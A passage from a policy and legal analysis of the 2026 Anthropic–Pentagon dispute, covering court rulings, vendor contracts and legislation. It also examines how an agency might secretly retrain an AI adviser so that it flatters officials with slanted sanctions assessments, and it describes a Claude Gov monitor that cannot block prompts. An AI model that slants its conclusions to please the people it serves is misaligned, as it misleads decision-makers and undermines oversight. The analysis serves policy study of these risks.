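Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

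In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic was asking for an exception to a rule.

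Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier could endanger sensitive systems, which bars that supplier from certain contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Together, the threats meant that Anthropic could neither keep its terms nor safely stop supplying the Pentagon.

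Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal determination of 3 March relied on two laws, as the technology trade association CCIA explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts within days. It eventually won in California and lost in Washington.

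The government's response could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Any company considering a candor clause now has to consider the risk of similar losses.

### What a vendor can do after delivery

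The Pentagon justified the designation mainly by saying that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy was only a promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

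A vendor that asks how an agency is using its adviser may give the agency grounds to replace it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

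In the sanctions case, a vendor in Anthropic's position would not notice if the director changed the adviser's instructions or filtered its documents. It would notice retraining only if the agency needed its help. (Lin's findings are about what Anthropic could do to Claude Gov. They don't establish whether the Pentagon could have retrained it alone.)

The vendor still controls the next version. Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they accept it. The judges in Washington thought this gave Anthropic continuing influence, because the Pentagon can't rely on models that remain "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes them. A vendor could therefore refuse to build a sycophantic successor. But that would do little about an old adviser that writes one assessment a week and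 doesn't need to be the latest model.

### What other companies agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. By May, eight companies had such agreements. According to Fortune (2026), only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

| Company | Terms on use | What it keeps after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No technical control, but it trains the next version |
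| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with added wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Cloud hosting, its own safeguards, cleared staff, a right to terminate |
| Google | All lawful uses, with a statement about uses the system is not intended for | No veto, and a duty to help adjust safety settings |
| Six others | "Lawful operational use" | Not public |

OpenAI's terms would do the most to protect candor. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that it runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. If OpenAI also keeps the weights to itself, an agency couldn't retrain the model without its help. OpenAI would then be in a much stronger position than Anthropic, because it wouldn't have to rely on the agency's word. But its safeguards look for surveillance and weapons use, so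 a slanted sanctions assessment would not trigger them.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the contract by changing its own policy. A candor clause could refer to the intelligence agencies' analytic standards in the same way, so that a later director who rewrote the standards would still be bound by the old ones. The clause would have to state explicitly which version applies, though. In the passages OpenAI has published, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date.

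Google appears to have kept much less control. Its contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions, according to reporting by The Information cited in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to the same reporting, cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Agreeing to adjust safety settings doesn't oblige Google to make its model flattering, but a company that has already promised to change its model's behaviour on request would find it harder to explain why it won't make another change.

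Outsiders can't check most of this. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI became public only through a lawsuit and with heavy redactions, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that Congress had not received the terms of the eight classified agreements. The public wouldn't know if one of these contracts contained a candor clause, or if the Pentagon had struck one out.

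### Do the companies' published rules cover government models?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, which the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes as a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest even when honesty is unwelcome. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should not be sycophantic. If these rules applied to government AI advisers, outsiders would at least have a written standard to hold the companies to.

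Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised model, so the constitution's passages on honesty may not fully apply to it. OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind the company's products, including those it offers to developers. It is less clear whether a model built for a classified network counts as one of those products.

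In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept published a Pentagon document that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation. A later version has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out the text.

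Even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase, a model that rarely refuses can still be candid. The dispute more strongly suggests that government versions can have their own specifications, which the public can't compare with the published rules. A company could fix this fairly easily by stating that its honesty rules apply to every model it supplies, including classified ones, and listing any exceptions. An agency could still override the rules after delivery, but the company would have made a public promise about what it delivered.

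### When the buyer defines truth

The government, as the buyer, can also write rules for the model. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the source of OMB's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking these rules pays for removing the model.

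Parts of this would help protect candor. If an official asked a company to make its adviser more positive about sanctions, the company could reply that its contract requires truthful answers. The rule about visible judgments closely fits the sanctions case, because the rewritten assessments contained a judgment that ministers couldn't see. Vendors can also show compliance by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications and test results, and under OMB's guidance, agencies are to obtain a way for users to report bad answers. An enforcer would want both the disclosures and the user reports.

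The agency decides whether the vendor has complied with the contract, and its officials are more likely to complain about unwelcome answers than welcome ones. Suppose an adviser makes 20 errors, of which 10 make a policy look worse than it is and 10 make it look better. Officials report eight of the unflattering errors and one of the flattering ones, and the vendor corrects all nine. The adviser now makes only 11 errors, but nine of them make the policy look better than it is. It has become more accurate but also more slanted, even though every complaint was justified and nobody asked the vendor to favor the policy.

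Officials who complain in bad faith could do more damage. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", and it does not mention bias in favour of the government of the day. A vendor that might have to pay for the removal of its own model has a reason to settle doubtful complaints in the agency's favour. Because the principles don't bind national security systems, an adviser like the one in the sanctions case might face pressure to please officials but have no duty to be truthful. "Truth-seeking" would protect candor much better if someone outside the agency reviewed complaints and also sampled answers that no official had complained about.

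### What a candor clause would need

"All lawful uses" would probably allow the director's retraining, since no American statute plainly forbids an agency to make its own adviser agreeable. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness only a floor, and argues that company limits need enforceable technical and contractual safeguards behind them. In plain words, a candor clause might read:

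- The agency will not retrain the adviser or change its standing instructions without first telling the company's cleared staff what it is changing and why.
- The agency will keep every version of the adviser, with its instructions and training data, and will lodge a hash of each version outside the agency.
- A cleared auditor, whom the agency can't dismiss alone, may compare the versions and read the reasons for each change.
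- If the agency breaks these terms, the company may report the breach to the congressional intelligence committees, withhold new versions and, after a notice period, end the contract.

The clause doesn't limit what the agency may use the adviser for, so it wouldn't contradict "any lawful use" wording. It would also protect the government. Michael warned in his memo on Anthropic that a model could contain "hidden biases" put there by its maker, and a record of versions would help the Pentagon investigate that.

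**Notice.** How well a notice requirement works under secrecy depends on who holds the adviser's weights. If the company hosts the adviser, an agency can hardly retrain it without the company knowing. If the agency has its own copy, the company must rely on the agency to report changes it may want to hide. Even when the company receives notice, classification may stop its cleared staff from telling their own board. Competition is less of a problem here, because an honest agency gives up very little by sending a notice. An agency's willingness to accept the term would also be a useful signal, since the agencies most eager to avoid it would be those planning a change they couldn't defend. But outsiders can't see that signal if the contract is secret.

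**Version records** are the contract term most likely to survive secrecy, because the agency can store an old model without showing it to anybody. It can keep the record until a court, a committee or a new government asks for it. Storage is cheap compared with the price of these contracts, so a rival company gains little by leaving the term out. An agency could still destroy the files or leave a version out of the record, and no hash would reveal a version that the agency never registered.

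**Audit rights.** An agency can dispute an auditor's need to know, as it can with the GAO. Audit rights are also the easiest term for a rival company to undercut, since many agencies would pay extra to keep outsiders away from their intelligence systems. A company that hosts the adviser could run some of the tests itself, but it would be checking its own product for a customer it wants to keep.

**Termination.** A company can't end a contract over a breach it never discovers. If it does discover one, the agency can go to another supplier, as Hegseth told Amodei it would. Suppose there are nine possible suppliers and each is 90% likely to insist on the clause, independently of the others. The chance that all nine insist is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the agency would probably find at least one that didn't. Termination also wouldn't switch off an adviser already running on the agency's machines.

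Enforcing the clause might also lead the government to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Washington ruling held that a company can be one even if it has no hostile motive. The dissenting judge, whom CCIA quotes, objected that this covers a contractor merely "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A candor clause restricts changes to the model instead of its uses, which might make a difference, but companies would still have good reason to worry about being designated.

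Much of the competition problem would disappear if every supplier had to include the same clause. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all AI companies, which is a step in that direction, but the Pentagon was free to refuse. The companies could agree to insist on a clause, but that might breach competition law and would last only until one of them agreed to sell without it. A legal requirement would be firmer, and the companies would then contribute mainly by supplying access and records.

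### Should a company have a veto?

Many people would object to a clause like this on democratic grounds. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Some critics of military AI partly share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it is worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

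One piece of evidence from the dispute supports the objection. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, it resembles a veto, and a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

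Anthropic replies that the government can always buy from somebody else. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That answers most of the objection, but not the part about embedded systems. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and during a war a supplier could do a lot of damage in that time by withholding its help.

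A candor clause is easier to defend because the director could still retrain the adviser, ministers could still ignore it, and no operation would have to wait for a company's consent. The agency would only have to leave a record of the retraining. The notice term would also be less strict than President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, which requires vendors to get the government's approval before they modify a system. The agency would have to inform the company but would not need its approval.

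The right to terminate is the contract term closest to a veto, and a government would have good reason to refuse it or insist on a long notice period. Companies arguably should not judge whether an adviser is candid, because they have their own interests and might describe the removal of a bias in their favour as corruption. It would be better for the company to keep the hashes and report missing notices, and for someone accountable to voters to decide whether the retraining was proper.

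Most other governments would have to buy their most capable models from a foreign company. They would be even less willing to let that company audit an intelligence adviser, since the company's home government might learn what the audit found. But a small state can't threaten a foreign supplier with anything like the Defense Production Act, so the supplier could more easily insist on a clause protecting candor if it cared enough to. An AI company in a one-party state would be in a far weaker position than Anthropic, which could at least refuse in public and then sue.

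## Would courts stop a government from retraining its advisers?

Anthropic took its dispute to federal judges, who serve for life. Only Congress can remove them, so a president who dislikes a ruling can't fire the judge as he could an inspector general. In the sanctions case, a judge could in principle order the agency to restore the old adviser. But a lawsuit over a secret retraining would probably fail long before a judge considered such an order.

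### Who could sue?

Nobody can sue over a retraining they haven't heard of, so suppose a newspaper reports the director's programme. An advocacy group that opposes the sanctions then asks a federal court to restore the old adviser.

To have standing to sue, the group would first have to show that it has suffered a concrete injury of its own, that the retraining caused the injury, and that a court order would probably fix it. Wanting an honest government isn't enough, because every citizen shares that interest. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that a taxpayer lacked standing to sue to make the CIA's spending public. It added that if nobody could bring such a case, this suggested the matter belonged to Congress and the voters.

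Secrecy makes an injury harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people the government was likely to target, but they couldn't show that it had monitored those conversations. The Supreme Court held, by 5 to 4, that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The injury they feared depended on five guesses, beginning with whether the government would target their contacts. The advocacy group's case would involve at least as much guesswork, because it would need to show that ministers relied on the slanted drafts, that they would otherwise have ended the sanctions, and that the group's own members would have gained.

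*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would make it harder to sue the government if a company had slanted its own model to please officials. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts. The Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. An AI company could similarly say that it made its model more agreeable because customers liked it that way.

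Someone the sanctions hurt directly would have a better chance in court. Suppose the government freezes a shipping firm's American bank account because the firm carries the neighbour's oil. The firm has plainly suffered an injury, and it could argue that officials relied on a corrupted assessment. But its lawsuit would be about the account, so the court could release the money without ordering anyone to change the adviser.

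### What law did the director break?

Even a plaintiff with standing needs a law to rely on, and the obvious candidates are weak. The 2004 act on analytic integrity gives officials duties but doesn't say that outsiders can sue over them. Executive orders normally state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. The Information Quality Act of 2000 calls for objectivity in information that agencies publish, but in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) a federal appeals court held that it gives the public no legal right to accurate information. If the director deleted the old model, he might have violated the Federal Records Act, but it is unclear whether a model's weights count as records, and private citizens generally can't sue under that act to recover them.

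Most lawsuits against agencies use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside a "final agency action" that is unlawful or arbitrary. An action is final if it completes a decision and has legal consequences. The agencies that dropped Claude on President Trump's orders told Judge Lin that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that argument for most of them, because their orders had made Anthropic lose customers. The director could make the same argument much more convincingly, since retraining the sanctions adviser doesn't directly change anybody's legal rights.

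The group might instead argue that the director had taken powers that the Constitution gives to Congress. That would be difficult because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that exceeding the authority a statute grants is not automatically a constitutional violation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since read *Dalton* broadly. It stopped aid groups from bringing a constitutional claim over the administration's refusal to spend foreign aid money in *Global Health Council v. Trump*, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Another article on the blog objects that courts had read *Dalton* narrowly for three decades. Lin also relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

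### Could the plaintiff get the evidence?

The government could also keep the order, the rewritten assessments and both versions of the model out of court. The state secrets privilege lets it withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three civilians died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report. The court upheld the refusal without reading it. Decades later the report became public, and it described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. (An appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005, because officials could reasonably have thought that details of the bomber itself were sensitive.)

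Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and claim the state secrets privilege. In the sanctions case, that would probably be the director who ordered the retraining. A 2009 Justice Department policy also required the attorney general's approval and barred claims made to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the attorney general also works for the president.

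The agency could refuse to confirm the retraining even after the newspaper story. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner whom the CIA had tortured wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. The Supreme Court still let the government block the testimony, because the contractors' answers would amount to official confirmation and could damage relations with foreign intelligence services.

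A vendor with a candor clause would have standing and a contract to rely on, but the privilege could defeat its claim too. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy and two contractors blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The court could not decide who was right without exposing secrets, so it left each side with what it had on the day the lawsuit began. The same outcome here would let the agency keep the retrained sanctions adviser.

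Sometimes a judge reads classified evidence alone. This could happen in the shipping firm's case, since the law on economic sanctions allows the government to show a court such evidence privately. The judge would then check whether the agency's assessments supported the freeze. If the retrained adviser had drafted them, they would strongly support it, and the firm's lawyers couldn't object to assessments they hadn't seen.

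### How far would the judge defer, and what could the judge order?

Judges also tend to accept the government's view of what national security requires. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job because the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not second-guess the denial, and noted that courts are reluctant to intrude on national security decisions unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. *Egan* is only about clearances, but government lawyers cite it much more widely. In March 2026, 149 former judges argued in the Anthropic litigation that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review, according to their lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026).

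A plaintiff who overcame all this might still win very little. A judge could set aside the retraining, but the agency could run the old adviser again only if it had kept a copy. The agency could also retrain the adviser again with better documentation. In three earlier cases mentioned in Lin's order, two about alleged terrorist groups and one about a Chinese company, the D.C. Circuit found that officials had followed the wrong procedure. The court sent the decisions back to the officials but left the designations in force in the meantime.

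A court's most useful order might be to tell the agency, at the start of the case, to preserve both versions of the adviser and the rewritten assessments. Parties to American lawsuits must already preserve relevant evidence, so even a weak case could protect the old model from deletion for a while. An outsider would have to trust the agency to comply.

There would be no lawsuit without the leak. Even with it, a court would most likely dismiss the advocacy group's case for lack of standing. The shipping firm and the vendor would get further, and the firm might recover its money, but neither would have much chance of changing what ministers read.

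### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic avoided most of these obstacles because the government punished it in public. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear appeals under one of the two laws Hegseth used, so Anthropic had to argue much the same case twice.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might covertly sabotage a system | "Any person", whatever the motive |
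| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon objected to a contract position, not to speech |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of having considered them | The Pentagon could make a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

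The difference in the laws explains part of this. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, which Lin read as aimed at covert acts and hacking. A company that openly insists on its contract terms does neither. Section 4713 also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, pointed out that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

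The two courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for its punishment, and whether the government would have done the same without them. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on Claude for two years. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon complained in its risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had set out to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the government acted because the company refused to accept "all lawful uses".

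They also tested the national security claim in different ways. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, then compared what officials said with what they did. Officials prepared the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered it. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the risk memo emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote it. Lin found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

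The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon's judgment. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If opacity is enough to justify government action, an agency can treat almost any AI supplier as a risk, or defend almost any retraining as a way to make a model more predictable.

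Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion and deception because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems to fit a law about supply chain attacks better, though the majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 but "adversary" in § 3252.

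On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also said that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the designation under § 4713 remains in force.

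### What the rulings mean for candor

Lin's order is encouraging because it came quickly. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had a preliminary injunction by 26 March, far sooner than any inspector general could have finished an investigation. Her method would also work in the sanctions case, where a judge could compare the director's stated reason for the retraining with his emails, the rewritten assessments and how quickly he approved the change.

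But Lin could do this only because the evidence was available. Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions on social media, the government filed its entire official record publicly, and Anthropic had its own copies of the negotiators' emails. Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally have to rely on the record the agency compiles. Lin admitted Michael's email from outside that record because she had already seen strong signs of bad faith. If an agency retrained its advisers in secret, it would compile the record, and no outsider would have copies of the emails.

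The rulings offer limited help to a company that refuses to make its adviser more agreeable. Lin's order leaves the government free to choose another supplier, so an agency could quietly let the contract lapse. Lin's reasoning would protect the company if the government punished it for public criticism. A company that objected only in private would have a weaker claim, and a classified contract might leave it no other way to object. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the refusal itself can justify excluding the company. Contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That caution would make it harder for the public to learn that an agency had asked for a slanted model.

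Neither court considered what a government may do to a model it already holds. Taken literally, the D.C. Circuit's definition of a supply chain risk might cover the director, since he manipulated the adviser's design to manipulate its function. But § 4713 only lets agency heads act against suppliers, so nobody can use it against an agency head.

### Closed hearings in Britain

A challenger would face fewer obstacles in British courts. They let anyone with a "sufficient interest" challenge a government decision, and they have often interpreted that phrase generously. In 1994 a campaign group, the World Development Movement, persuaded a court to overturn the government's decision to fund the Pergau dam in Malaysia, although the group had lost nothing. An advocacy group in the sanctions case would have a reasonable chance of getting a hearing.

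Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge in a civil case can also hear secret evidence in a closed session, which the claimant and their lawyers can't attend. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, stays to represent the claimant's interests. Special advocates can read the evidence, argue that the government should disclose more of it and cross-examine witnesses. Once they have read the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the claimant without permission.

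Many British lawyers dislike this procedure, including most of the special advocates who responded when the government proposed extending it to civil cases. A claimant may be the only person who knows the answer to a secret accusation. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), Britain's Supreme Court refused to allow closed trials of civil claims without Parliament's approval. Lord Kerr warned in that case that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead".

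That objection is weaker for a retrained adviser. The evidence would be two versions of a model and a folder of rewritten assessments, and the special advocate could find out anything the advocacy group knew about them. The special advocate would mainly need an expert with security clearance to run both versions on the same source documents. This would be a considerable improvement on *Reynolds*, where even the judges didn't read the accident report.

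Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, can assume that a complainant's allegations are true and decide whether the conduct would be lawful, without making the agency confirm anything. In 2015 it ruled that Britain's arrangements for receiving intercepted communications from the United States had been unlawful until the government disclosed more about them. But the tribunal mostly deals with intrusions on people's rights, and a slanted assessment doesn't intrude on any particular person's rights.

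A British claimant would still have to identify a law that the director broke. British judges also defer to the government on national security. The Supreme Court insisted on this in the 2021 *Begum* case, when it criticised a lower court for substituting its own view of a security risk for the home secretary's. So the sanctions case would probably get further in London than in Washington, but fail because no law forbade the retraining. Other countries with independent judges could copy special advocates fairly easily. Letting judges see the evidence would make little difference where the government can dismiss them at will, as the Stuart kings did.

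## What can a legislature forbid, demand or refuse to fund?

A legislature could pass the law against secret retraining that a court would need. The closest American provision is section 6603 of the defense act for 2026, which might be misread, on a quick reading, as already banning what the director did.

### What section 6603 leaves open

Section 6603 adds two provisions to an earlier law on AI in the intelligence agencies. The first requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that run on classified networks. The second requires the agencies' chief AI officer to set standards for testing models, including for fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Under a "rule of construction", neither provision may be read as authorising an intelligence officer to direct a vendor "to alter a model to favor a particular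 viewpoint".

Under Section 6603 of the FY2026 NDAA, an intelligence officer can't cite the new testing standards as authority for ordering a slanted model. The officer can still rely on any other power, such as the agency's ordinary authority to specify what it buys. The rule is therefore weaker than a prohibition, although the summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, calls it one. The rule still matters, because without it an official could have argued that a "fairness" test entitled the agency to demand a model with the opinions it wanted.

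Even if Section 6603 were a ban, it would not apply to the director in the sanctions case. It covers orders to vendors, and he used the agency's own engineers. It also expressly excludes every department outside the intelligence agencies. Changing the adviser's instructions or the documents it receives arguably doesn't "alter a model", and he could insist that "the sanctions are working" is a finding, not a viewpoint. The section also sets no penalty and requires no record of changes.

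A prohibition might read: "No federal officer, employee or contractor may change an AI adviser, its instructions or its sources, or direct anyone else to do so, in order to make its conclusions favour a policy, party or official regardless of the evidence." That would cover the director, but a prosecutor would have to prove his motive. So the law would also need a filing rule, which could read: "Anyone who puts a retrained adviser into use must store the previous version and, within 15 days, send the reasons for the retraining to the congressional intelligence committees."

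Congress already writes filing rules like this. Under section 1061 of the same defense act, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason and the expected duration, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. ("NDAA" is short for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill.)

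### What the 2027 bills would add

The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, S. 4615, has other AI provisions besides its analytic standards. Section 703 would have the agencies review their methods for testing models and track incidents that compromise an AI system's integrity. It would also require a policy on AI agents, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to consider rules for logging what agents do and for reporting changes to them. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's definition of agents excludes the sanctions adviser, because it leaves out any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output" for a person to act on.

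Section 705 would require a classified report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on "novel" uses of AI an agency is considering. A use is novel if it is missing from the agency's own inventory, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or counts as high-impact under the executive branch's policies. The committees would probably hear about the sanctions adviser, including its risks and test results, before it went into service. They would not hear about the retraining, because an adviser that still drafts the same weekly assessment has no new use. Congress could require them to be told by adding "material retraining of a system already in use" to the definition, though a director who acted quickly could still finish the retraining between two reports.

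Two other parts of the bill would be good models for a stronger rule. One would require the president to notify the committees within 15 days of any decision to materially change intelligence sharing with Israel, and to describe the change and its objectives. The other, section 706, would put a label on AI outputs used in choosing targets for lethal strikes. The label would name the model and a person to contact, and stay attached as the output passed between agencies. If sanctions assessments carried a label that also gave the model's version, a minister could see that the good news began when the version changed. Section 306 would also help, by making it harder for an agency to stall a whistleblower who wants to reach Congress.

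The defense bills mostly concern weapons, security and procurement. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a House programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents, and Senate sections on human oversight and on sources for AI outputs. It lists no rule on retraining advisers from either chamber. The 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but the deadline is January 2028, and only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have very few users. An adviser that writes for a few ministers could easily be one of them.

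Like S. 4615, the defense bill still appeared to be pending in early December. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest the war in Iran. By mid-October only a committee had approved the Senate version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January.

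### Three bills about companies

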